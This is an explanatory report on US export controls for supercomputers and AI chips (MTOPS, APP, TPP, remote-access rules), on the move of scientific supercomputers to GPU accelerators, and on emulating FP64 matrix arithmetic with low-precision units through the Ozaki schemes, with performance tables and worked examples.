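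Regulators had to keep raising their limits. The level that defined a supercomputer rose from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993. The licence-free limit for civilian buyers in third-tier countries was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. By 2004, exporters to those countries had to file reports only on computers above 190,000 MTOPS. These limits had different legal functions, but together they show how quickly ordinary hardware reached the controlled speeds. Buyers could also expand a machine after delivery or link several together, though in 1998 GAO found no evidence that countries of concern had done so with American computers.

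A computer's speed was a rough guide to the danger of exporting it. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, found that a computer's value to a weapons programme depended above all on good test data. According to the study, China was likely to gain most from faster machines, while a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers.

In April 2006, the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), in a rule the Federal Register published as *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula is

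APP = sum of (W × R) over all processors,

where R is the peak number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second, in trillions. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised design of the classic Crays, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). Shorter number formats count for nothing, which made APP a measure of traditional scientific computing.

AI chips needed a different measure. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China using a score that multiplied operations per second by bit length, but only for chips that could also exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia then made versions with slower links for the Chinese market. In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about links and adopted total processing performance:

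TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and a chip's TPP is its highest score in any format. The main threshold is 4,800, with lower ones for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Based on the peak speeds of its matrix units, in trillions of FLOP/s, Nvidia's H200 scores as follows if it counts as a non-vector processor:

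| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.3 × 67 | 20 WT |
| TPP, from FP64 alone | 67 × 64 | 4,288 |
| TPP, from FP16 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 |

The official TPP is therefore about 15,800. Removing the chip's FP64 units would reduce its APP to zero but leave its TPP unchanged. If Nvidia instead kept the FP64 units and removed all the faster units, the chip would be just as good for traditional simulation but would fall below the main threshold. Regulators can use TPP to restrict AI chips without restricting FP64 performance itself, but this helps scientists only if someone makes chips with FP64 units and no faster ones.

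Both measures remain in use. As of August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires an APP figure for computers, and a signed safeguard plan for high-performance ones going to countries of concern. For AI chips, it requires a purchase order and the total TPP. The promise of peaceful use dates from the era of scientific supercomputers, and the paragraphs on AI chips set no equivalent condition on what the chips may run.

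### Chinese centres and the 2022 supercomputer rule

China built its largest supercomputers itself from American parts, which made them harder to control than a single imported Cray. In February 2015, the Commerce Department added the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled American goods to listed organisations, and usually cannot get one. The department said it believed the university's Tianhe supercomputers, which used Intel processors, were supporting "nuclear explosive activities". In April 2021, it added three chip design organisations and four more supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, for supporting China's military modernisation.

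These centres also served civilian scientists. A listing applies to the whole institution, so the government does not have to separate climate runs from weapons runs, but it cuts off both. The listings also gave China a reason to replace American parts, much as the delayed Cray had done in India. In June 2016, the Wuxi centre's Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China, became the fastest computer in the world.

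The October 2022 rules went further by restricting supplies to any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a covered item will go into a machine with at least 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64, or 200 petaFLOP/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Roughly 1,500 H200s would reach the FP64 limit. The control applies whatever the machine is used for, including weather forecasting and warhead simulation. BIS issued it together with the first controls on AI chips, but it defines a supercomputer by performance in FP64 and FP32, the longer number formats used in traditional simulation.

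### Remote access to chips

By 2026, a Chinese company could use chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre in another country. US officials had a similar concern during the Cold War. In a meeting record released by the CIA, they consider whether to bar visitors from communist countries from using university supercomputers or to let them in and have the managers monitor their work.

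In January 2026, the United States set terms for selling certain AI chips to China. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers must screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Licence applicants must also list remote users from China and several other countries. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

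A further rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers rented computing. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, and operators that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

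At 15,824 TPP each, about 760 H200s would reach 12 million. Their combined FP64 peak would be 51 petaFLOP/s, about half the level in the 2022 definition of a supercomputer. A Chinese company that rented them for materials simulation would meet the same test as one training a language model, since the test depends only on the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing. It is less clear whether the control covers Chinese universities and weather services, because it refers to companies. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, so it treats at least one kind of computing differently according to its purpose.

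## Graphics processors become the common hardware, 2008 to 2026

In October 2022, the United States restricted supercomputers and AI chips in the same set of rules. By then, the largest American scientific supercomputers ran on accelerators similar to those AI companies were buying. Supercomputer builders had turned to accelerators first, mainly because electrical power limited what they could build.

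### Why power limits favoured accelerators

Until about 2005, each generation of chips had smaller transistors that worked at a lower voltage. A new chip could hold more transistors, switch them faster and still use about as much power as the old one. Then voltages stopped falling, because transistors at still lower voltages leaked too much current. A processor's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. So clock speeds levelled off, and designers had to make chips faster by adding more arithmetic units that worked in parallel.

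An ordinary processor core spends much of its energy managing instructions so that a single task finishes quickly. A GPU applies one instruction to dozens of numbers at once, so it spends less of that energy on each calculation. Designers developed GPUs for games, where a chip repeats the same calculation for millions of pixels. Simulations similarly update millions of cells.

The Jaguar supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, built from ordinary processors, reached 1.76 petaFLOP/s on HPL in 2009 and used 7.0 megawatts. In 2012, the laboratory converted Jaguar into Titan by installing newer processors and adding 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Titan was ten times as fast and used 8.2 megawatts. Most of the added speed came from the GPUs, though three years of general progress in chipmaking also explain part of the gain.

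The machines in this table follow the change from 2008 to 2024. The FP64 rates are for ordinary arithmetic units, without matrix units.

| Machine | Accelerator | Peak per accelerator, FP64 / FP16 (teraFLOP/s) | HPL that year (petaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | IBM PowerXCell 8i | 0.1 / – | 1.03 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Titan, 2012 | Nvidia K20X | 1.3 / – | 17.6 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
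| Summit, 2018 | Nvidia V100 | 7.8 / 125 | 122 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Sierra, 2018 | Nvidia V100 | 7.8 / 125 | 95 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Frontier, 2022 | AMD MI250X | 47.9 / 383 | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| El Capitan, 2024 | AMD MI300A | 61.3 / 981 | 1,742 | 29.6 | 58.9 |

At Roadrunner's efficiency, El Capitan would have needed about 4,000 megawatts, the output of several large power stations. Even with El Capitan's greater efficiency, Livermore had to raise the electricity supply to its computing site from 45 to 85 megawatts to run two machines of this class at once, according to *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025).

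### From a games console to matrix units

IBM built Roadrunner for weapons work at Los Alamos, and it was the first computer to pass one petaFLOP/s on HPL. Its accelerator was a version of the Cell, a chip that Sony, Toshiba and IBM had designed for the PlayStation 3. The original Cell had one ordinary core and eight simple arithmetic cores that were fast in FP32 but slow in FP64, which games did not need. The laboratories needed FP64, so IBM produced a version that was much faster at it. Programmers had to divide each code between the Cells and separate AMD processors and manage data transfers between them. IBM soon abandoned this line of chips, and Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down in 2013.

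Titan's GPUs had a larger market because Nvidia also sold GPUs to gamers in huge numbers. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let scientists use the chips for general calculation. It then added fast FP64 and error-correcting memory for scientific customers. Oak Ridge wanted Titan for civilian research.

Demand from AI shaped the next step. Nvidia's V100, announced in May 2017, was its first chip with matrix units. It had 640 of them, and in each clock tick one unit multiplied two 4-by-4 blocks of FP16 numbers and added the result to a third block, usually in FP32. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At 1.53 billion ticks per second, the chip could therefore do

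640 × 128 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations per second,

or 16 times its FP64 rate.

Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore both used the V100. The US Energy Department had announced in November 2014 that it would buy Nvidia's future GPUs for the two machines, two and a half years before Nvidia announced the matrix units. The department was buying the GPUs to run simulations faster, but they also provided a large capacity for AI arithmetic. Summit's 27,648 GPUs had a combined FP16 peak of about 3.5 exaFLOP/s.

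The weapons laboratories had to rework their codes for Sierra. Hill lists five programs that ran 7 to 28 times as fast after moving to GPUs, including one for earthquakes and one for reactor safety. The programmers also wrote a software layer called RAJA, which lets the same code run on different makers' chips. They used it to move four major codes to El Capitan with 12 to 41 times less labour than the move to Sierra had taken. Most of the work of adopting GPUs thus had to be done only once, and the laboratories can now change supplier with fairly little work as long as the next chip works in a similar way.

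Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass one exaFLOP/s on HPL. Its AMD MI250X processors had matrix units for FP64 as well as for shorter formats, which doubled each one's peak FP64 speed on dense matrices to 95.7 teraFLOP/s. The Energy Department's scientists had a use for FP64 matrix units, though AI training has little. The department wanted to use about 20 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, and Frontier used about 19 megawatts per exaFLOP/s in its first listed run.

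### Inside El Capitan's MI300A

In Frontier, the CPU and the GPUs are separate parts with separate memories, so a program often has to copy data from one to the other. El Capitan's MI300A combines CPU and GPU in one package. It has 24 CPU cores, 228 GPU compute units and 128 gigabytes of memory that both can use directly, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights* (2025). A compute unit is a block of arithmetic circuits that share instructions. AMD builds the package from three pieces of silicon with eight CPU cores each, six with 38 compute units each, and eight stacks of memory.

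The GPU part runs at up to 2.1 billion ticks per second. Its peak rate in each format is the number of operations one compute unit can do per tick, multiplied by 228 units and by the clock speed:

| Format | Operations per unit per tick | Peak (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 128 | 61 |
| FP64, matrix units | 256 | 123 |
| FP32 | 256 | 123 |
| FP16 and BF16, matrix units | 2,048 | 981 |
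| FP8 and INT8, matrix units | 4,096 | 1,961 |

The MI300A's FP16 figure is almost the same as that of Nvidia's H200, a chip made mainly for AI. Its TPP, the US export measure described earlier, is about 15,700, more than three times the main threshold for AI chips.

According to Hill's slides, the design was influenced by the needs of the three weapons laboratories' multiphysics codes, which combine several physical processes, but the chip was also "optimized for AI workloads". AMD made a closely related chip, the MI300X, for AI companies by replacing the three CPU pieces with two more GPU pieces and adding memory. Much of the engineering therefore served both markets. Rob Neely, who directs the weapons computing programme at Livermore, told AMD he was excited to have a system "dialed in for both modeling and simulation and AI workloads".

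### How the same chip runs both jobs

In a simulation on El Capitan, each MI300A holds one block of the grid in its memory. The compute units update the cells, mostly in FP64, and the CPU cores handle work that is hard to run in parallel. At the end of each time step, the chips exchange the values along the edges of their blocks over the machine's network. In a training run, each chip holds some or all of the model's parameters and processes its own share of the text. The CPU cores prepare the text, and the matrix units do the multiplications in BF16 or FP8. The chips then use the same network to combine the parameter changes they have calculated.

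Simulation and AI training share the memory, network, cooling and power supply, and differ mainly in which arithmetic circuits they use. Many simulations leave the matrix units almost idle, while training makes little use of the FP64 circuits.

Fast memory helps both. Livermore reran a fluid-mixing calculation with 97.5 billion cells that had once used all of Sierra. Each El Capitan node (a group of four accelerators with their shared equipment) did 3.95 times as much work as a Sierra node, by Hill's figures. El Capitan's MI300A is 7.1 times as fast as Sierra's V100 on the HPL benchmark but moves data to and from memory only 4.2 times as fast, so the gain was much closer to the increase in memory speed than to the increase in arithmetic speed. MARBL, a newer code that simulates nuclear fusion, ran only 2.35 times as fast per node on a test problem.

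AI companies' demand for fast memory can therefore benefit science. In June 2026, SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, ranked 21st on HPL but eighth on HPCG, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It scored slightly higher than Switzerland's Alps on HPCG, although Alps is more than three times as fast on HPL.

### El Capitan and LineShine

In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine new to the TOP500 list, took first place from El Capitan. LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and has no GPUs or other accelerators. It uses the LX2, a Chinese processor with 304 CPU cores. Both machines kept the same scores and positions on the November list. The chip counts and peak performance per chip in this table are calculated from TOP500's core counts and total peaks.

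| | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | about 45,000 MI300A | about 45,400 LX2 |
| FP64 peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 63 | 60 |
| HPL (exaFLOP/s) | 1.809 | 2.198 |
| HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | 16.7 | 7.92 |
| HPL-MxP divided by HPL | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | 17.41 | 22.00 |
| Power (MW) | 29.7 | 42.2 |

LineShine is faster on both FP64 tests, and El Capitan is about twice as fast on HPL-MxP, which allows short formats. Dividing the HPL-MxP score by the HPL score gives a rough measure of how much a design favours AI. If a chip split each 64-bit arithmetic unit into four 16-bit ones, its FP16 speed would be four times its FP64 speed. LineShine's ratio is close to four, and so is that of Fugaku (4.5), a Japanese machine that also has only CPUs. TOP500 takes LineShine's low ratio as a sign that the machine has no dedicated low-precision hardware. At the other extreme, CHIE-4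 has a ratio of 24.4.

A large machine with a low ratio can still pose a risk to a compute agreement, because the ratio does not account for size. LineShine does 2.4 times as much HPL-MxP arithmetic per second as CHIE-4, even though CHIE-4's ratio is nearly seven times as high. If training ran as fast as HPL-MxP, LineShine could complete the 6 × 10²⁴ operations of the earlier language model example in about nine days, and El Capitan could do so in about four. Real training might well be slower, particularly on LineShine, because most AI software targets GPUs.

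Chipmakers can also raise the ratio by removing FP64 units, which some have begun to do, without making the chip any better at AI. And the ratio depends on how well engineers tune each benchmark. Germany's JUPITER and Japan's ABCI 3.0 use the same generation of Nvidia GPU, but JUPITER's ratio is 7.9, while TOP500 lists two results for ABCI 3.0, with ratios of 16.4 and 8.3. Calculating the ratio from the chips' peak rates would avoid the tuning problem, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer's figures or test the chips themselves.

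### What counts as an AI chip

LineShine makes it hard to define an AI chip by its type. A rule for GPUs and other accelerators would cover the MI300A and exempt the LX2, though the two chips have almost the same FP64 peak. The LX2 is a CPU in the sense that it runs an operating system and ordinary programs without a separate host processor, but TOP500's figures imply that each of its cores does 128 FP64 operations per clock cycle. That is eight times as many as one of the MI300A's CPU cores and the same number as one of its GPU compute units.

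A definition based on low-precision speed works better, but LineShine is a borderline case. Each LX2 achieved about 175 teraFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, less than half the speed of an MI300A but more than the peak of the V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The LX2's FP64 peak gives it a TPP of about 3,900 under the US export formula. Its official score would be no higher if its speed only doubles each time the numbers halve in length, as the HPL-MxP result suggests. A score of 3,900 is below the main threshold of 4,800, although the lower thresholds for compact chips might still apply.

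Drafters could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more ordinary server processors as CPU designers widen their cores. They could instead measure a site's total low-precision capacity, whatever its chips are called. LineShine would then count as a large machine, with about half of El Capitan's capacity judging by HPL-MxP scores.

Export controls probably encouraged this design, because the Shenzhen centre could not obtain American GPUs (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) saw LineShine more as a sign of China's wish for self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. A compute agreement that restricted GPUs by name would give other states a similar reason to build large machines from CPUs, although LineShine needs about 17% more power than El Capitan for the same HPL speed.

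### Fewer new machines on the list

The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest in its 33-year history "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The list a year earlier had 45, The Next Platform reported. But accelerators were in 291 of the 500 systems, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), up from 277 in June. One new system, the US Energy Department's Lux, ranked 14th and uses AMD's MI355X GPUs. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal.

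According to the trade publication Network World, cited by 翁, the organisers' explanation is that growth has moved to "AI factories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. They also see a shift from capability systems, which run one enormous problem, to capacity systems, which run many jobs for many users. The amount of AI hardware supports their explanation. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing equals more than 15 million H100s. All 500 listed machines together score 19.57 exaFLOP/s on HPL, about the combined FP64 peak of 290,000 H100s. The two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic, but the gap is large enough to show that most AI hardware is outside the listed machines.

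The TOP500 also has gaps because a machine appears only if its owner runs HPL and submits the score. Some owners run the test when they install a machine but never submit the result, The Next Platform notes. For private AI clusters, the test is mostly a distraction (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*). Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system that uses H100s and ranks seventh, is an exception. This reluctance is not new, so it probably does not explain the whole fall from 45 to 27, but it limits the list's value as an inventory for a compute agreement. The list gives the location, chips and speed of many public scientific machines but omits most of the largest AI clusters.

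## Number formats converge, 2012 to 2026

AI companies now buy far more accelerators than laboratories do, and chipmakers have given a growing share of each chip to the short number formats that AI uses. Scientists have adapted by using fewer digits in simulations that can tolerate it and, in the rest, by combining low-precision operations to get FP64-quality results. On some chips, the second method is now faster than using the FP64 units.

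### Rough solutions and accurate corrections

Mixed-precision iterative refinement, the method behind the HPL-MxP benchmark, does most of a calculation in a short format and still reaches an FP64 answer. Suppose a computer has to solve 7x = 1 and has only a rough value for 1/7, 0.14. Its first answer is 0.14. Multiplying back gives 7 × 0.14 = 0.98, which is 0.02 short of 1. The computer multiplies this shortfall by 0.14 to get a correction of 0.0028, so the answer becomes 0.1428. Another round gives 0.142856, and the true value begins 0.142857. Each round makes the error 50 times smaller, even though every correction uses the same rough 0.14.

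It still has to calculate the shortfall accurately. With only two digits, it would round 7 × 0.1428 = 0.9996 to 1.0 and calculate a shortfall of zero, leaving nothing to correct.

For a system of n equations, the computer factorises the matrix in a short format such as FP16, and the factors serve the same purpose as the rough 0.14. It calculates each shortfall and adds each correction in FP64. The factorisation takes about ⅔n³ operations, and each round of correction takes only about 4n². With 100,000 equations, the factorisation takes as many operations as about 17,000 rounds, so even after ten rounds more than 99.9% of the arithmetic is in the short format.

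The method fails when the rough solution is too inaccurate. If the computer took 1/7 to be 0.30, every round would make the error 10% larger. With matrices, the risk of failure depends on the condition number, which measures how strongly a small change in the matrix can alter the solution. At a condition number of 1,000, the solution can lose about three decimal digits of accuracy, which is nearly all that FP16 has. As a rule of thumb, refinement becomes unreliable above a condition number of about 2,000 with FP16 factors and about 17 million with FP32 factors. Simulations easily reach the lower limit. To find the steady temperatures along a metal bar divided into N cells, a computer solves a system with a condition number of about 0.4 × N², which passes 2,000 at around 70 cells. Programmers can then switch to FP32 factors, or use the FP16 factors to guide a more robust solver that needs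 more rounds.

### A weather model in FP32

Some models don't need results in FP64. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the world's leading forecasting models. In *Single Precision in Weather Forecasting Models* (2017), Váňa, Düben and colleagues converted almost all of its variables from 64 bits to 32. They found no noticeable loss of accuracy in year-long simulations or in ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and the model ran about 40% more efficiently.

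ECMWF switched its operational forecasts from FP64 to FP32 in May 2021 and used the computing time it saved to raise the number of vertical layers in its ensemble from 91 to 137. *More Accuracy with Less Precision* (Lang et al., 2021) reports that the extra layers made the forecasts more accurate overall, despite the lower precision.

FP32 is enough for a forecast because its seven digits are far more precise than the observations the forecast starts from. A century-long simulation may need FP64 for some running totals, because FP32 can miss slow changes. The move to FP32 brings scientific computing only part of the way to the 16-bit and 8-bit formats used in AI training.

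### FP64 hardware from the H100 to Rubin

While some scientists were learning to do without FP64, chipmakers began to reduce native FP64 performance. This table lists each chip's highest native FP64 rate, using matrix units where those are faster, and its FP8 matrix rate, both in teraFLOP/s.

| Chip | Native FP64 | FP8 | FP8 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 37 | 4,500 | 122 |
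| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1.2 | 4,500 | 3,750 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 96 | – | – |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 123 | 1,961 | 16 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 | 5,000 | 64 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 | – | – |
| AMD MI430X (due 2027) | over 200 | – | – |

The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet. The table halves the sheet's FP8 rate of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. The B200 and B300 figures come from the rates collected in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). For a rack of 72 chips of a slightly faster B300 version, Nvidia lists 100 teraFLOP/s of FP64, or about 1.4 per chip. The Rubin figures, also from Nvidia, are preliminary.

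AI customers have little use for FP64, which takes up a lot of silicon. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 of these and the more precise version of FP8 has four, so by this rule one FP64 multiplier needs about as much space as 175 FP8 multipliers. Matrix units save energy. Bayraktar (2025), an Nvidia engineer, gives figures for an older manufacturing process in which fetching and decoding an instruction uses 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used for the arithmetic in a single FP16 multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction does far more arithmetic at once, which reduces the overhead to 22%.

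The B300, from the same generation as the B200, is the extreme case. Nvidia rebalanced its matrix units towards FP4, raising the FP4 rate from 9,000 to 14,000 teraFLOP/s and cutting throughput in FP64 and INT8, an 8-bit integer format, by a factor of about 30. With Rubin, Nvidia restored FP64 to roughly the B200's level. It also lists 200 teraFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication on Rubin, which the chip reaches by emulating FP64 on its low-precision units.

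AMD has instead split its range between the MI455X for AI data centres and the MI430X for high-performance computing, though both share one architecture, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*. AMD (2026) projects that the MI430X will have more than six times Rubin's native FP64 rate. The MI300A in El Capitan served both markets, so the split suggests that AMD no longer thinks one chip can lead in both.

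A low FP64 rate matters even to programs that memory speed used to limit. The metal-bar calculation does about 0.3 operations for every byte it moves, which left most of an H200's arithmetic units idle. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), who all work for AMD, calculate that AMD's MI455X can do only 0.21 FP64 operations in the time it takes to move a byte, so arithmetic would limit the metal-bar calculation on that chip. Rubin can do 1.5, so memory would still be the limit there. They also measured 131 pieces of scientific programs on an AMD MI355X and projected the results onto the newer chips. About 50 of them would become limited by arithmetic on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X.

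### Multiplying in exact slices

Emulation can compensate for the missing FP64 units, at least for matrix multiplication. The leading methods derive from one that Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, and both main versions use arithmetic that can be done by hand.

Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to find 1234 × 5678. It can slice each number in two, 12 and 34, 56 and 78, and multiply every slice of the first by every slice of the second:

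| Slices | Product | Shift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 56 | 672 | × 10,000 | 6,720,000 |
| 12 × 78 | 936 | × 100 | 93,600 |
| 34 × 56 | 1,904 | × 100 | 190,400 |
| 34 × 78 | 2,652 | × 1 | 2,652 |
| Total | | | 7,006,652 |

The total is exact because no step involved rounding. Leaving out 34 × 78, the product that adds least to the total, would save a quarter of the multiplications and give 7,004,000, an error of 0.04%.

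The Ozaki scheme does the same with whole matrices. It scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, then slices every number into pieces of a few bits, which turns each FP64 matrix into a stack of low-precision ones. The matrix units multiply these, and the program shifts the products and adds them up. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) showed that even the slicing and final addition can use integer instructions, so the method works on a chip with no FP64 hardware.

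The slices must be short enough for the matrix unit to add up their products without rounding. FP8 units keep their totals in FP32, which can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If no slice is larger than 16, no product exceeds 256, and the unit can add 65,536 products exactly. Rounding would do more harm here than in ordinary arithmetic. The lecture slides *GAMM ANLA2025* (2025) explain that Nvidia's matrix units round towards zero, so when the data do not average to zero, most of the errors go in the same direction and add up.

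With s slices per number, the full method takes s² matrix products. FP64 needs seven INT8 slices, which makes 49 products, or 28 if the program drops the smallest ones. FP8 holds fewer significant bits, so it needs 11 slices and 121 products, or 66 without the smallest. For FP16, the count depends on how many terms the unit adds in each sum, because a longer sum leaves less room in FP32 for each product. By Mukunoki's figures, the full method takes 25 products for sums of eight terms and 64 for sums of 4,096.

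### Multiplying by remainders

The cost of slicing grows with the square of the number of pieces. In 2025, Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura published a second version, Ozaki II, in which it grows only in proportion. It uses remainders, as in this calculation of 17 × 23 with the divisors 7, 8 and 9:

| Divisor | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Product | Remainder of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
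| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 4 |

The answer must leave remainders of 6, 7 and 4. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one number from 0 to 503 does so, because 7, 8 and 9 share no common factors and multiply to 504. To find it, the program multiplies each remainder by a constant that it can work out in advance:

6 × 288 + 7 × 441 + 4 × 280 = 5,935.

Dividing 5,935 by 504 leaves a remainder of 391, which is 17 × 23. The constant 288 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and 0 when divided by 8 or 9, so it affects only the first remainder. Each of the other two constants likewise affects only its own remainder.

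To multiply two FP64 matrices, the program scales them and truncates their entries to large integers. This truncation is the main source of error. For each divisor in a set, the program then forms two matrices of remainders and multiplies them exactly. Uchino and colleagues take the divisors from a list that starts 256, 255, 253, 251, and all the remainders fit in INT8. The product of two 53-bit numbers has up to 106 bits, and 14 divisors are enough to cover it. One FP64 matrix product therefore takes 14 INT8 products, plus one more if the program uses a trial multiplication to choose better scaling factors.

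FP8 fits this version badly because it can represent every whole number only from −16 to 16. That limits the divisors to at most 32, and too few suitable ones exist in that range to cover even FP32. Uchino and colleagues allow larger divisors by splitting each remainder into two FP8 pieces. That would normally take four multiplications, as 1234 × 5678 did, but Anatoly Karatsuba's old trick reduces them to three. In that example, the machine can multiply the sums of the slices, (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 6,164, then subtract the 672 and 2,652 it already has to get 2,840, the total of the two middle products. The twelve divisors need three products each, for a total of 36.

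| Version | Low-precision products per FP64 matrix product |
|---|---|
| Slices, FP16 (sums of 4,096 terms) | 64 |
| Slices, INT8 | 49, or 28 without the smallest |
| Slices, FP8 | 121, or 66 without the smallest |
| Remainders, INT8 | 14, or 15 with better scaling |
| Remainders, FP8 | 36, or 37 with better scaling |

These product counts limit how much faster emulation can be than native FP64. The B200 can do 122 FP8 or INT8 operations in the time it takes to do one native FP64 operation, so emulation with 14 INT8 products could be at most 8.7 times as fast as the native units. The MI300A can do only 16, so emulation could hardly speed it up. On the B300, emulation with 36 FP8 products could be about 100 times as fast as native FP64, mainly because the chip's native FP64 is so slow.

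### Nvidia's automatic safeguards

Early versions left the user to choose the number of slices. Too few gave wrong answers without warning, and too many wasted time. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) presents software that chooses the number of slices automatically.

The software first looks for infinities and "not a number" (NaN) codes, which mark invalid results. If it finds any, it uses the native FP64 units. Otherwise it estimates how many extra bits the data need. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, so the software adds the largest exponent in the row to the largest exponent in the column and subtracts the exponent of the largest product. For example, in a row (1024, 1) and a column (1, 1024), the largest number in each is 2¹⁰ and both products are also 2¹⁰, so the estimate is 10 + 10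 − 10 = 10 extra bits. If the two large numbers had been multiplied together, the estimate would have been zero. The software adds one more bit for safety and converts the total to a number of slices. If emulation with that many slices would be slower than the native units, the software uses the native units.

In tests with the precision fixed at 55 bits, the checks added less than 10% to the running time. Emulated multiplication was up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on the GB200, a server product with B200-class chips, and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000. The RTX Pro 6000 gains more because its native FP64 is much slower. Data that needed more slices would reduce both speedups.

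Schwarz and colleagues also tested the method on matrices that other researchers had designed to expose flaws in this kind of arithmetic. Emulation with a fixed number of bits and no safeguards gave large errors once the numbers varied enough in size, but the safeguards kept errors at the level of ordinary FP64. In a complete matrix factorisation on the RTX Pro 6000, which includes work other than multiplication, the speedup fell to at most 3.7 times. The automatic version matched the accuracy of native FP64 throughout, while a fixed 55 bits was slightly faster but slowly lost accuracy as the matrices grew.

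Nvidia added emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in CUDA 13.0 Update 2. Existing programs can therefore use the emulation without anyone rewriting the mathematics.

### Tests on three chips

Świrydowicz and colleagues measured the remainder version on one AMD and two Nvidia chips. The table shows its speed relative to each chip's native FP64 units, with 16 divisors for INT8 and 12 for FP8. The GB300 contains B300-class chips.

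| Matrix size | MI355X, INT8 | B200, INT8 | B200, FP8 | GB300, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 4,096 | 1.01 | 2.10 | 1.25 | 28 |
| 16,384 | 1.79 | 3.65 | 1.77 | 58 |
| 32,768 | 2.03 | 3.51 | 1.85 | 67 |

Emulation works best on large matrices because the work of splitting and reassembling the numbers grows with n², while the multiplication grows with n³. On the MI355X and B200, it slowed the multiplication of small matrices. Awkward sizes also reduced its speed. With 4,097 rows instead of 4,096, emulation on the MI355X could lose more than 25% of its speed, compared with less than 5% for native FP64.

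Emulation sped up FP64 on the GB300 by 67 times, mostly because the chip's native FP64 is so slow. With emulation, it reached 74 teraFLOP/s, compared with 66 for the MI355X's native units and 36 for the B200's. The result is still useful because it puts a chip with almost no FP64 hardware slightly ahead of one with plenty.

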